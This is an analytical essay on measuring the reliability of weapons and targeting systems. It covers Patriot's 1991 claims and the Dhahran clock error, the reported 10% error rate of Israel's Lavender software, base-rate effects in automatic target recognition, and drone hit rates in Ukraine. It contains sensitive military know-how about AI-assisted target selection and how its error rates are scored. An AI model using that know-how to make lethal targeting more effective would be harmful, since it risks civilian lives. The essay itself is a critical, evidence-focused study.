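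The 24% is 35 deaths out of 148. The share falls to 17% when the wounded are included, out of 615 killed or wounded, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Friendly Fire*. The study's chapter *Avoiding Fratricide* also compares the 35 deaths with the 20,000 or more Iraqis killed, a ratio of under 0.2%. The number of Iraqis killed roughly reflects how much deadly force the Americans used, so it is closer to an exposure unit, although it leaves out force that killed nobody.

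The study attributes the high share partly to very low total American losses and to the fact that, by the end, almost all the shooting was American. Both factors can change the share without American troops becoming any better or worse at recognising their own side, so it is a poor measure of reliability. If the enemy had killed 1,000 Americans instead of 113, the same 35 friendly-fire deaths would have been 3.4% of the total. If better armour had cut deaths from enemy fire to 50, they would have been 41%.

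The share of deaths caused by friendly fire can fall while total deaths rise. Suppose that very strict rules for opening fire had cut friendly-fire deaths from 35 to 15 but had let the enemy kill 153 Americans instead of 113. The share would have fallen from 24% to 9%, while total deaths would have risen from 148 to 168. The Office of Technology Assessment warns of this trade-off and therefore advises against trying to eliminate fratricide.

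Part of the rise from 2% to 24% also came from better detection. Only American tanks fired depleted uranium shells in 1991, and these left traces on whatever they hit, so a quick test could prove that an American tank had destroyed an American vehicle. Investigators had no such test in earlier wars. Researchers who later reviewed medical records from the Second World War, Korea and Vietnam found that friendly fire accounted for at least 12% of casualties wherever the data were good. As with the air strikes on Islamic State, the recorded figure had been low partly because people rarely looked.

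The share of casualties is still useful for ranking the causes of a country's own losses. The study argues that commanders in a war their country is sure to win should deal with those causes in order of size. A general could therefore use the share to decide whether to spend money on IFF or on armour. But it does not measure how safe it is for a pilot to fly past Patriot, because the three deaths of 2003 would be a large or small share of the total depending on how hard the fighting was on the ground.

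## Patriot's interceptions and its missed Scud in the 1991 Gulf War

Patriot's errors in 2003 were shots at aircraft it should not have engaged. After the 1991 Gulf War, people disagreed about how often it had intercepted incoming missiles. Its deadliest failure in that war was a Scud it did not fire at.

Iraq launched about 80 modified Scud ballistic missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia. In *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War*, Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues (1999) estimate that Patriot engaged about 44 of them, 28 over Saudi Arabia and 16 over Israel. All the Patriots launched at one Scud count as a single engagement.

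### From 100% to 9%

| Date | Success rate | What counted as a success |
|---|---|---|
| 30 January 1991 | 100% (33 of 33) | Scud "destroyed" |
| 15 February 1991 | 98% (41 of 42) | Scud "intercepted" |
| March 1991 | 96% (45 of 47) | Scud "successfully intercepted" |
| February 1992 | About 70% | Warhead destroyed, disabled or diverted from the defended area |
| April 1992 | 59% | Warhead destroyed, diverted or weakened |
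| April 1992 | 52% | Warhead destroyed |
| April 1992 | 25% | Warhead destroyed, with high confidence |
| September 1992 | 9% | Warhead destroyed, with strong evidence |

The first three figures come from General Norman Schwarzkopf, President George H. W. Bush and the Army. *Evaluation of U.S. Army Assessment of Patriot Antitactical Missile Effectiveness* (Hildreth, 1992) collected these and other official statements, which show how loosely briefers used the word "intercepted". On the night of 25 January, a Patriot reportedly hit a Scud over Riyadh but missed the warhead, which fell into the city, exploded and killed one person. The next day's briefer counted this as an interception and said that 16 of the 18 interceptions over Saudi Arabia had completely destroyed the Scud. Four days later, Schwarzkopf claimed 33 Scuds destroyed out of 33.

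Crews also had a misleading indicator, a symbol that appeared on the operator's screen when a Patriot's warhead seemed to have exploded at the expected time. Patriot's chief engineer said the fuse could set off the warhead at up to six times the maximum distance for a likely kill and the computer would still record a kill. The Patriot might not even have been near a Scud's warhead, because Iraq's modified Scuds tended to break up as they fell. According to the House Committee on Government Operations' *Performance of the Patriot Missile in the Gulf War* (1992), at least 45% of the 158 Patriots launched went towards debris or false targets.

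By February 1992 the Army was claiming success against more than 80% of the Scuds engaged over Saudi Arabia and more than 50% over Israel. In *Operation Desert Storm*, Davis (1992) of the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office) told Congress that the evidence did not support these figures. In April the Army lowered its claims to 70% and 40%. These rates give about 20 successes in 28 engagements over Saudi Arabia and about 6 in 16 over Israel, or 26 out of 44, which is the 59% in the table.

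The Army claimed that 52% of the warheads, or about 23, had been destroyed. That leaves about three successes in which a Patriot had diverted a Scud or weakened its explosion, and excluding them lowers the rate by 7 percentage points. The larger fall, from 52% to 9%, came from requiring stronger evidence that a warhead had been destroyed. The Army had high confidence in about 11 of its 23 cases, and GAO found strong evidence for about 4 of those 11. Strong evidence included a recovered Scud with Patriot fragments or holes in it, or radar data showing debris after the Patriot exploded. For the other seven, the Army had weaker evidence, such as radar data showing that a Patriot had come close.

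The summary of GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) applies the 9% to "Patriot launches" in one sentence and to engagements in another. Nine percent of 158 launches would be 14 destroyed warheads, while 9% of 44 engagements is 4. The count by Sullivan and colleagues confirms that engagements are the right unit. If each missile counts as a trial, the four warheads come to 2.5% of launches. The Army left the number of missiles out of its assessment, and Patriot's deputy project manager told GAO it was irrelevant to effectiveness. It is irrelevant to someone under a Scud, but it matters to a commander with a limited supply of missiles.

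GAO concluded that the data to establish Patriot's true success rate did not exist, so the 9% does not mean that Patriot failed 91% of the time. Many of the remaining 40 engagements were unresolved, and none of the Army's three grades (warhead kill, mission kill and no kill) fit them. Hildreth recommended adding "probable" and "unknown".

### Counting a lack of damage as success

The Army relied heavily on a draft report from its Ballistic Research Laboratory, which assumed that Patriot had destroyed a warhead unless somebody found warhead damage on the ground. Davis found that the report had information on only about a third of the Saudi engagements. One engineer had done the fieldwork in 24 days, arriving days or weeks after each impact, by which time people had often filled the craters and removed the debris. The supposedly disabled warhead in one photograph was a fuel tank.

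In the air strikes on Islamic State, unreported civilian deaths made the error rate look too low. Here, undiscovered damage made the success rate look too high. Suppose that Patriot stopped only 10% of the Scuds it engaged, and that investigators found the damage from a third of the others. Counting every case without damage as a success would give:

10% + (90% × 2/3) = 70%

This happens to match the Army's revised figure for Saudi Arabia, but the inputs are invented, so it says nothing about the true rate.

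Charles Zraket, a former president of the research organisation MITRE, defended using ground damage to judge Patriot's performance before the House committee. A Scud warhead held 500 to 600 pounds of explosive, enough to demolish almost any house. Dozens of Scuds had fallen in inhabited areas without widespread devastation, so he argued that something must have stopped the warheads. This argument is reasonable for a city but weak for the desert or the sea, where many of the claimed kills came down. The committee also found that some Scuds that Patriot had never engaged had warheads that were duds or only partly burned, so a warhead's failure to explode did not prove that Patriot had hit it.

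The evidence from Israel was better because investigators there searched promptly and systematically after each attack. The Army's own figure for Patriot's success rate was lower in Israel than in Saudi Arabia. This is consistent with searchers missing failures in the Saudi desert, but differences in how crews operated Patriot may have contributed too. The Israelis also used a stricter definition of success, counting any explosion on the ground as a failure. Reuven Pedatzur, an Israeli defence analyst, testified that Israeli officers credited Patriot with hitting one warhead and perhaps damaging two others.

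### What television cameras could show

MIT physicists Theodore Postol and George Lewis used news footage to check the Army's claims. Postol had already argued that damage in Israel was greater after Patriot arrived than before. The difference was not statistically significant, but it was hard to reconcile with a 96% success rate.

A television camera records a frame every thirtieth of a second. A Scud at high altitude travelled about 70 metres in that time, while a Patriot had to explode within about 5 to 10 metres to destroy it. The footage therefore could not prove a hit, but it could prove a miss if the distance was large enough. Postol and Lewis measured the gap between the Scud and the Patriot's fireball in the first frame that showed the explosion. They called it a clear miss only if the gap was at least three times the distance the Scud moved between frames. Because the Patriot could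 have exploded up to one frame earlier, they had to allow for one frame of movement:

(3 − 1) × 70 metres = 140 metres

Filming at an angle makes the gap and the movement look shorter by the same proportion, so the ratio still holds.

GAO's *Postol's Video Analysis* (1992) reports Postol's early results as 24 clear misses in 31 attempts. In the other seven, the fireball covered the Scud, and Postol thought two or three of these were hits, though none destroyed a warhead. Postol (1992) described to Congress one case in which a Patriot seems to have hit a piece of fuel tank, while the warhead flew on and exploded on the ground about 11 seconds later.

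Peter Zimmerman, a physicist who testified at the same hearing, objected that video always shows the Patriot exploding late, so a clean hit looks like a miss behind the Scud. The objection holds for measurements of one frame's movement, but the threshold of three already allows for it. Experts GAO consulted raised other problems, including the lack of depth in the pictures and the possibility that broadcasters had spliced different engagements together. They concluded that the footage could not be used to determine how many Scuds Patriot had hit or missed. GAO did not do its own technical review of the tapes.

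Sullivan and colleagues examined the method as a panel appointed by the American Physical Society. They found the technical objections to it "largely wanting" and thought the Army should have used the footage. By then Postol and Lewis had scored at least 27 of the 44 engagements. If none of those 27 warheads was destroyed, Patriot could have destroyed at most 17 of 44, or 39%, so the Army's 52% would be too high. The result still depends on correctly identifying the warhead. Postol and Lewis took it to be the leading object that emerged from the debris, because it should have slowed down least. Stein and Kantelis, who worked for Patriot's manufacturer, Raytheon, and Zimmerman accepted the panel's general lessons in their reply but disputed many of its main findings.

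The Army maintained that Patriot had been operationally successful even though it lacked scientific proof. Stein, quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *New US House Committee Report Will Say Patriot Missile Failed*, also defended its record by pointing out that the coalition had held together, Israel had stayed out of the war and few civilians had died. Patriot may well have helped with all of this, but these outcomes cannot show how many warheads it destroyed, because a missile that missed could still have reassured the public.

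### The clock error at Dhahran

On the evening of 25 February 1991, a Scud hit a barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, killing 28 American soldiers and wounding about 100. Alpha Battery, the Patriot unit protecting the nearby air base, had been running continuously for more than 100 hours and did not fire. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traced the failure to the way the battery's computer converted time.

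The system clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers. To predict a Scud's position, the computer had to convert this count to seconds, which means multiplying it by one tenth. One tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one third has none in decimal, and the computer's registers held only 24 bits. The conversion therefore lost about 0.0000000954 seconds per tick. A hundred hours contain 3.6 million ticks, so the total error was:

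3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 = 0.34 seconds

After first detecting a possible Scud, the computer calculated a "range gate", the region where the missile should appear next, and ignored everything outside it. Finding the object inside the gate confirmed that it was a Scud. A clock error moved the gate by the distance a Scud would travel in that time, at roughly 2,000 metres per second:

| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the gate (metres) |
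|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

Patriot could not track a Scud once the gate had shifted by half its width, which happened after about 20 hours. After 100 hours, the shift was five times as large.

On 11 February, two weeks before the missed Scud, the Army received Israeli data showing a 20% shift after eight hours. Officials did not calculate when tracking would fail, because they assumed that nobody ran the system for that long. They released corrected software on 16 February. Five days later they warned users about "very long run times" without giving a number of hours. Restarting the system, which took 60 to 90 seconds, would have reset the clock.

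The Seattle Times' *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (1991) reports that the new software reached Saudi Arabia on 24 February, while GAO says it reached Dhahran on the 26th. Both dates can be right if the software was in transit between them.

The Israelis found the shift because they had attached data recorders to their Patriots. American commanders had decided against using recorders, fearing that the devices might shut the system down.

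### Why 100 hours can be weak evidence

One hundred batteries that each run for one hour accumulate 100 battery-hours, as does one battery that runs for 100 hours. No gate shifts by more than 7 metres in the one-hour runs, so the fault never prevents tracking, but the battery that runs for 100 hours cannot track a Scud for the last 80 hours.

Dividing failures by total hours treats these two records as equivalent, which is correct only if the risk is the same in every hour. Suppose that engineers test 3,000 batteries for an hour each, with simulated Scuds, and find no failures. By the rule of three, the upper bound is 1 failure in 1,000 hours. If the risk were constant, a battery would have at least this chance of running for 100 hours without a failure:

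e^(−100/1,000) = 90%

Every battery with this software would be unable to track Scuds after about 20 hours. More one-hour tests would tighten the bound without revealing the fault.

The probability of failure on demand also depends on how long the battery runs. If a Scud is equally likely to arrive at any time and tracking fails at exactly 20 hours, the average probability of missing it during a run of *T* hours is (*T* − 20)/*T*, which is 17% for a 24-hour run and 80% for a 100-hour run. Restarting every eight hours would prevent the fault from disabling the battery, but would take it offline for about 18 minutes in 100 hours, or 0.3% of the time.

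Total operating hours are useful for faults that are equally likely at any time, such as some electronic failures. For a fault that grows the longer a system runs, a reliability claim needs to give the time since the last restart and the longest run tested. Patriot's designers expected it to stay in one place for only a few hours, so a record from such short deployments might have been accurate but irrelevant to Dhahran.

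The type of target also matters. Patriot's original targets were aircraft flying at up to about 670 metres per second, a third of a Scud's speed. If the range gate were the same size for both, a battery would have to run for about 60 hours before an aircraft at that speed fell outside it, compared with 20 hours for a Scud. A battery could therefore have passed a 48-hour test against aircraft even though it had lost the ability to track Scuds more than a day before the test ended.

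### Missed threats and wrong shots

The Army's figure of 45 out of 47 covered only Scuds that Patriot fired at, so it excluded the one that killed 28 people. Including it would lower the rate from 96% to 94%. Hildreth mentions a few cases in which system failures stopped Patriot from engaging, but gives no exact number. A success rate per engagement can rise when a weapon fails to fire at difficult targets.

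Counting only wrong engagements has a similar flaw. Suppose that an air defence weapon faces 100 hostile missiles and 1,000 friendly flights, and that its owners can choose how certain the software must be before it fires:

| Setting | Hostile missiles missed | Friendly aircraft attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Never fires | 100 of 100 | 0 of 1,000 |
| Fires only when very certain | 30 of 100 | 1 of 1,000 |
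| Fires readily | 5 of 100 | 10 of 1,000 |

A weapon that never fires would score best on the last column alone. A manufacturer could also quote the 5% rate of missed missiles from one setting and the 0.1% rate of attacks on friendly aircraft from another, although no single setting achieves both. The two rates need to come from the same setting and software version, under the same conditions. Some changes improve one rate without worsening the other. For example, correcting Patriot's clock presumably helped it track Scuds without making it more likely to fire at aircraft.

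A reliability claim also has to define a missed threat. Patriot units deliberately let some Scuds fall into the sea or empty desert, and these should not count as misses. On 14 February, debris from two Scuds destroyed a house and slightly injured four people near Hafr al-Batin. This exposed a gap in Saudi Arabia's defences, but it should not count as a miss either, because the area was outside Patriot's coverage.

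Launches at false targets should be counted as wrong shots. Those in 1991 apparently hurt nobody, but a missile launched at a target that does not exist may hit a friendly aircraft, as happened to the F/A-18 in 2003 if Hawley's account is right. Davis noted that the Army's assessment of Patriot's performance in 1991 did not state how many such launches there had been.

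## Lavender and the error rate of software that marks targets

In the war in Gaza that began in October 2023, the Israeli military reportedly used software called Lavender to classify people. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine and its sister publication Local Call, drew on accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers. They said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that about 10% of its marks were wrong. Lavender was not an autonomous weapon, because people approved the attacks, but an autonomous weapon that selected people as targets would need software that does the same job.

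### Where the 10% came from

Lavender's purpose was to flag anyone who seemed to belong to the armed wing of either Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, however junior. According to Abraham, it drew on surveillance of most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and rated how likely each person was to be a militant.

At first, officers used Lavender only as an aid. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked by hand a random sample of several hundred people it had marked, and found that it had correctly identified their affiliation with Hamas in 90% of cases. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without thoroughly checking the reasons for a mark or the raw intelligence behind it.

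An error in this sample was a person the software marked who did not belong to the group. Some of the people wrongly marked had a loose connection to militants and others had none, so the error count depends on how strong a connection the analysts treated as membership. Abraham's examples include police and civil defence workers, relatives of militants, and people who shared a militant's name and nickname.

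If the sample had 300 people and 30 errors, the 95% interval would run from about 7% to 14%, or roughly 2,600 to 5,200 of the 37,000. Sampling error is probably a smaller problem than changes made after the sample was checked. The 10% applies to later marks only if the software, the definition of a militant and the cut-off rating all stayed the same, and one of Abraham's sources said that the army used a lower cut-off for attacks on days when it was short of targets. Lowering the cut-off would normally raise the share of wrong marks, because it adds people the software rates as less likely to be militants.

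The analysts could also be wrong. *Definitions and Performance Measures*, a textbook chapter on automatic target recognition, notes that what testers call the truth about an image is more realistically expert opinion. Testers can avoid this problem by placing known tanks on a range, but they can't set up a similar test with members of a clandestine group. If the analysts relied on the same intelligence as the software, they would have repeated some of its mistakes, and the 10% error rate would be too low.

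### The Israeli military's account

The Israeli military (IDF) denied using an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is one. It told The Guardian that Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. It said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently and to assess the expected civilian harm separately. A few days later, UPI reported that IDF spokesman Nadav Shoshani had defended the use of Lavender to collect and analyse information about alleged Hamas targets.

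In both accounts people make the final decision, but the accounts differ on how much those people checked. One of Abraham's sources said that staff often served only as a "rubber stamp" and typically spent about 20 seconds on each target to make sure it was male, according to an excerpt published by Longreads (2024). The IDF's reply describes what its rules require, which does not establish what officers did in the first weeks of the war, and it gives no error rate.

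Outside evidence has not settled whether the 10% error rate is accurate. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, concludes that nobody can fully judge the reported claims unless the IDF opens its systems. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four Israeli digital tools, including Lavender, relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. This is a reason to distrust Lavender's marks, but it is not a second measurement of the error rate. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) still relies mainly on reporters' interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts for its information on Lavender. The 10% figure is therefore best treated as a report by officers with first-hand knowledge of one unpublished check.

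### What the 10% excludes

Even if the 10% figure is exactly right, it is an error rate per person marked, not a rate of wrong attacks or civilian deaths.

Lavender's error rate excludes bystanders. Another system, Where's Daddy?, reportedly alerted the military when marked people returned home, often to their families, according to The Conversation. If a strike killed a militant and six relatives, the analysts' method would record one correct mark and no error. A rate of civilian harm has to include those six deaths, even if planners expected them.

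It also excludes strikes on the wrong house, or on a house that the marked person had left. Abraham's sources described attacks on homes where the target was absent. Suppose that 90% of marks are right and that the marked person is at home in 80% of strikes, whether or not the mark is right. The share of strikes that hit a militant is then:

0.9 × 0.8 = 72%

The other 28% hit no militant whom the software had marked, nearly three times the reported error rate.

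On the other hand, many of the people marked may never have been attacked. Ten percent of 37,000 is 3,700 people wrongly marked, not wrongly killed, and under the US directive a wrong mark is not an unintended engagement until somebody uses force. The share of errors among the people attacked could be lower than 10% if officers started with the people rated highest, or higher if they attacked whoever was easiest to find at home, because a civilian has less reason to hide than a militant.

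Human approval also changes the error rate, by an amount that depends on what the person checks. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 marks are wrong and that 20 of those 100 are women. An officer who rejects every woman removes those 20 errors but none of the 80 wrongly marked men, which leaves 80 errors among 980 marks, or 8.2%. If the officer approves an attack on one of these men, the case is ambiguous in the same way as the bakery reported as an ammunition store, because the commander intended to attack that man, but only as a militant.

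### Errors per object seen and per target declared

If Lavender assessed all 2.3 million residents and wrongly marked 3,700 of them, its error rate among people who were not militants was roughly 1 in 600. (This ignores any militants it failed to mark.) The same errors give a rate of 1 in 10 when divided by the number of people it marked.

An invented example with objects instead of people shows how much the two rates can differ. Of 10,000 objects, 100 are hostile. The software finds 95 of them and wrongly flags 1% of the 9,900 that are not hostile.

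| | Declared hostile | Not declared hostile | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |
| Total | 194 | 9,806 | 10,000 |

The software is right about 9,896 of the 10,000 objects, so it is 99% accurate. It is wrong about 99 of the 9,900 harmless objects, or 1%. But 99 of the 194 objects it declares hostile, or 51%, are harmless, so an officer who fired at all 194 would hit more harmless objects than hostile ones.

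Accuracy is a particularly poor guide here. Software that never declared anything hostile would classify all 9,900 harmless objects correctly and have an accuracy of 99.0%, slightly higher than the 98.96% of the software in the table.

As with Patriot, the error rate per harmless object matters most to the people the software might flag, and the error rate per declared target matters most to whoever has to decide whether to fire.

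### When hostile targets are rare

The gap between the two rates depends on how common hostile objects are. Let *s* be the share of hostile objects that the software flags and *q* the share of harmless objects that it flags. Then:

right flags / wrong flags = (hostile objects / harmless objects) × (*s*/*q*)

In the example, this is (100/9,900) × (0.95/0.01), or 0.96 right flags for each wrong one. The ratio *s*/*q* is called the likelihood ratio. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a study of tools that predict violent reoffending, calculates that when 1% of cases are positive, the likelihood ratio must be at least 99 for half of the flags to be right. The software in the example has a ratio of 95, so slightly fewer than half of its flags are right.

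Keeping the same software and changing only the number of hostile objects gives:

| Hostile objects in 10,000 | Right flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,750 | 50 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 90 | 9% |
| 100 | 95 | 99 | 51% |
| 10 | 9.5 | 99.9 | 91% |

A manufacturer that tested on equal numbers of hostile and harmless objects could truthfully report that 1% of declared targets were wrong. On a battlefield where 1 object in 100 was hostile, half of the same software's declared targets would be wrong. To bring that share down to 1%, the software would need a likelihood ratio of 99 × 99 = 9,801, meaning it would have to be 9,801 times as likely to flag a hostile object as a harmless one. If it still found 95% of hostile objects, it could flag only about 1 in 10,300 harmless objects.

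Patriot did much better than that in 2003 when errors are counted per sortie. Its rate of 1 error in 20,500 friendly sorties gives a likelihood ratio of about 20,500, assuming it identified every Iraqi missile it should have engaged. But hostile missiles were so rare that 18% of its engagements were still errors.

Overlooking this effect is a common error called base-rate neglect. *Base rate neglect in computer science education* (2022) measured it among students on an introductory machine-learning course, who might go on to build such software. One known remedy is to work with counts of objects instead of percentages, as in the tables above.

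A person who reviews each flag can lower the share of errors. To cut it from 51% to about 1% of the 194 flags without rejecting any correct ones, the reviewer would have to spot 98 of the 99 errors. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared how cadets from the US military academy at West Point and members of the public identified aircraft. Some participants dropped their own identification in favour of an AI system's wrong one, though the cadets did so less than half as often as the public. That is encouraging about military training, but these participants had formed a view before they saw the advice, whereas an officer with 20 seconds and a name on a list probably has not. The experiment also tested only whether people followed wrong advice, and did not cover dangers that the software fails to mention.

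### Horizontal and vertical measures

Researchers at the US Air Force Institute of Technology named these two kinds of analysis "horizontal" and "vertical". Laine (2005), in *Optimization of Automatic Target Recognition with a Reject Option*, combined horizontal analysis for engineers with vertical analysis for the warfighter. In the first table above, horizontal analysis divides the 99 harmless objects declared as targets by the row total of 9,900 harmless objects, and vertical analysis divides them by the column total of 194 declared targets.

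Kerns (2007), in *Automatic Target Recognition User Interface Tool*, warned that the vertical measures can be poor even when the horizontal ones are good, if the objects that software classifies well are rare and those it classifies badly are common. Kerns also noted that the frequency of each kind of object is hard to determine, and built a spreadsheet in which users could enter their own estimates and see how the vertical measures changed. A vertical rate for a future war therefore depends partly on a forecast of how common each kind of object will be. A manufacturer can measure horizontal rates in advance, but should publish with them the mix of objects it assumed when calculating the share of declared targets that would be wrong.

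The horizontal and vertical measures tend to stay close when a test contains equal numbers of each class. In *A Hybrid Template-Based Composite Classification System*, Turnbaugh (2009) tested a classifier on handwritten digits, using 50 images of each digit. It averaged 78% by the horizontal measure and 83% by the vertical one.

These researchers also let software decline to label an object, which is another way to improve a rate. Suppose the software in the example answers "unknown" for its most doubtful flags, removing 80 wrong ones and 25 right ones. The share of wrong flags falls from 51% to 21% (19 of 89), but the software now finds only 70 of the 100 hostile objects. Turnbaugh's method guards against this by setting a minimum share of objects that must get a label, alongside maximum error rates. *A mathematical framework to optimize ATR systems with non-declarations and sensor fusion*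 (2008), by Laine and the dissertation's supervisor, Bauer, uses limits of this kind because the harm of labelling a friend as hostile is hard to express as a number.

Turnbaugh's "critical error" rate is less suitable for a claim about fratricide, because it is the share of all objects that are either friends labelled hostile or enemies labelled friendly. By that measure, the software in the example makes 104 critical errors in 10,000 objects, or about 1%, but only the 99 false flags could lead to an attack on something harmless.

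### How tests score a false alarm

A test also needs a rule for civilian objects that resemble military ones. *Definitions and Performance Measures* discusses whether, when a military truck is a target, flagging the civilian version of the same truck should earn the software credit or count as a false alarm. One option is a "don't care" class, whose members have no effect on the score. This makes sense for test equipment left on the range, but putting the civilian truck in this class would remove from a weapon's record the error that endangers civilians. A claim about civilian harm therefore has to count flagging that truck as a false alarm.

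*Traditional and Recent Approaches for Infrared Small Target Detection* (2026) describes the probability of detection as the main operational measure in its field. This measure ignores false alarms, so software could score 100% by declaring a target at every pixel. Researchers therefore also report a false-alarm rate, often calculated as the area of the false detections divided by the area of the image. By this measure, ten one-pixel false alarms count the same as one ten-pixel false alarm, even though a weapon might fire ten times in the first case and once in the second.

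Researchers in radar imaging have moved from the probabilities of detection and false alarm towards accuracy and average precision, according to *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025). Precision is the share of declared targets that are correct, so it is a vertical measure, but it applies to the benchmark's mix of targets and background. Recent methods have nearly saturated the benchmarks. Their scores are good evidence that the software can recognise the vehicles in the test images, but much weaker evidence of how it would perform in a city where hardly any of the vehicles are military.

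Checking a low false-alarm rate in the field is laborious. By the textbook's estimate, verifying a rate of 0.001 false alarms per square kilometre would require identifying every vehicle in an area nearly the size of Connecticut. Under the rule of three, a smaller area of 3,000 square kilometres would be enough if the software raised no false alarms there. But software that only just met the standard would have only a 5% chance of raising none.

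### Frames, detections and tracks

A video camera adds another difficulty because it records the same object many times. Suppose that software examines one harmless object at 30 frames a second and raises one false alarm per million frames. A million frames take:

1,000,000/30 = 33,333 seconds = about 9.3 hours

An error rate of one in a million therefore means a false alarm about every nine hours for each object in view. With 100 objects in view, it means one every five or six minutes.

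It is also unclear what counts as one false alarm. In the textbook's example, the software mistakes a rock for a target in every frame, which could count as 30 false alarms a second or as a single one. Suppose a camera films ten harmless vehicles for an hour each, producing 1,080,000 frames, and the software declares one vehicle hostile for ten continuous seconds.

| Errors | Exposure | Rate |
|---|---|---|
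| 300 frames with a false alarm | 1,080,000 frames | 1 in 3,600 |
| 1 unbroken false alarm | 1,080,000 frames | About 1 in a million |
| 1 unbroken false alarm | 10 hours of film | 1 in 10 hours |
| 1 vehicle wrongly declared hostile | 10 vehicles | 1 in 10 |

The rate of one in a million comes from counting 300 misclassified frames as one error while still dividing by the total number of frames. The arithmetic is correct, but the software wrongly declared one vehicle in ten to be hostile, and it did so for ten seconds, which may be long enough to fire. A rate per frame is consistent only if it counts both errors and exposure in frames.

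Successive frames are not independent, either. If they were, a designer could make the weapon wait until the software had classified a vehicle as hostile in ten frames in a row, and an error rate of 1 in 3,600 per frame would make a mistake practically impossible. This precaution works against random flicker in the image. It does little when a vehicle looks hostile from a certain angle, because the vehicle will look almost the same a thirtieth of a second later. In the example, the software made the same mistake in 300 consecutive frames.

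For the same reason, a long clean record can provide little evidence. Suppose the 1,080,000 frames had produced no false alarms. Treating the frames as independent gives an upper bound on the false alarm rate of about 3 in a million. But they come in ten clusters of 108,000, one for each vehicle. If the correlation between frames of the same vehicle is 0.1, the clustering correction applied to the Gettysburg's missiles makes the frames equivalent to about 100 independent trials, and the upper bound rises to 3%. Still images can have the same weakness, since testers usually count one vehicle in two images as two targets. A test on 1,000 images might include only a few dozen vehicles.

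Counting tracks removes most of this repetition, but a track doesn't always correspond to one object. A car that passes behind a building may reappear as a new track, and two cars close together may merge into one track. For a weapon, the most useful trial is one encounter with one object, from when it comes into view until it leaves or the weapon fires. An error is a decision at any point in the encounter to attack something harmless.

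Software that rates people has a similar problem if it updates its ratings. Suppose it reassesses 10,000 harmless people every day and wrongly marks one of them each time. After 100 days it has made 100 errors in a million assessments. The error rate per assessment is the same whether those errors endanger one person, marked every day, or 100 people, each marked once.

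## Hit rates of attack drones in Ukraine

Lavender's reported 10% was a rate of wrong targets, whereas most figures quoted for attack drones in Ukraine are hit rates. Missing a tank is a different failure from hitting a civilian bus. People chose the targets in the strikes covered below, so the figures are weak evidence about software that selects targets, but they show how much a success rate depends on which missions it includes.

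### From request to explosion

Jakub Jajcay, a former Slovak officer, spent six months of 2024 and 2025 with a Ukrainian team that flew first-person-view (FPV) drones in the Donbas. The operator of an FPV drone wears goggles that show its camera view and usually flies it into the target, where it explodes. In *I Fought in Ukraine and Here’s Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck*, Jajcay (2025) reported that 43% of the team's sorties succeeded, meaning that the drone reached the intended target, identified it correctly, hit it and exploded.

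The 43% leaves out missions that commanders requested but the team declined because of weather, technical problems or electronic interference. Including them lowers the rate to between 20% and 30%, which implies that the team flew 47% to 70% of the missions requested.

Enemy jamming brought down the drone in 31% of sorties. Ukrainian jamming that nobody had warned the team about accounted for another 3%, and interference from other drones for at least 3%. In about 10%, the drone hit the target but its warhead did not explode. If these groups do not overlap, roughly 10% of sorties failed for other reasons, including dead batteries, crashes into trees and ordinary misses.

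Suppose commanders request 1,000 missions and the team flies 600. About a quarter of the drones had faults that prevented take-off, so the team has to prepare 800. At Jajcay's rates, jamming and interference bring down 222 of the 600, and another 60 hit without exploding. The other 60 failures are split using invented numbers, with 30 drones crashing on the way, 12 going after the wrong object and 18 missing. That leaves 258 successes.

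| Denominator | Number | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Missions requested | 1,000 | 26% |
| Drones prepared | 800 | 32% |
| Drones launched | 600 | 43% |
| Drones that reached the target area | 348 | 74% |
| Drones aimed at the right target | 336 | 77% |
| Drones that hit it | 318 | 81% |

Soldiers who call for a drone need the first rate, because a drone that never takes off doesn't help them. The last rate is a fair measure only of the warhead.

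A unit can also improve its rate per launch by declining more missions. Jajcay's commanders sometimes insisted on flying when enemy jammers were almost certainly on. If they had cancelled the 186 flights that enemy jamming brought down in the example, they would still have hit 258 targets, but the rate per launch would have risen from 43% to 62% (258/414). Cancelling those flights would have been sensible, since it would have saved $93,000 at about $500 a sortie, but it would not have made the drones more reliable. Reports of a rate per launch should therefore include the number of declined missions.

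Most of the team's sorties were against targets that a mortar or another drone had already hit. A damaged vehicle is presumably easier to hit than a moving one. Somebody else had also already identified these targets, so the sorties did little to test whether the team could tell a right target from a wrong one. Fewer than 10% of missions achieved a precision strike that only an FPV drone could have made.

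Jajcay was not selling drones and collected the statistics himself, but the statistics cover one team in one sector, and he does not give the number of sorties. If there were 100 sorties, the 95% interval would run from 33% to 53%. The technology has also changed, and some newer drones trail a fibre-optic cable, which makes jamming impossible.

### Software that flies the final approach

Kateryna Bondar reports much higher figures in CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, for which she interviewed dozens of Ukrainian military officials and Ukrainian and American manufacturers. She writes that guidance software raises the success rate from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. She also describes this as three to four times the chance of success, which fits only a starting rate near 20%, since a rise from 10% to 70% would be sevenfold.

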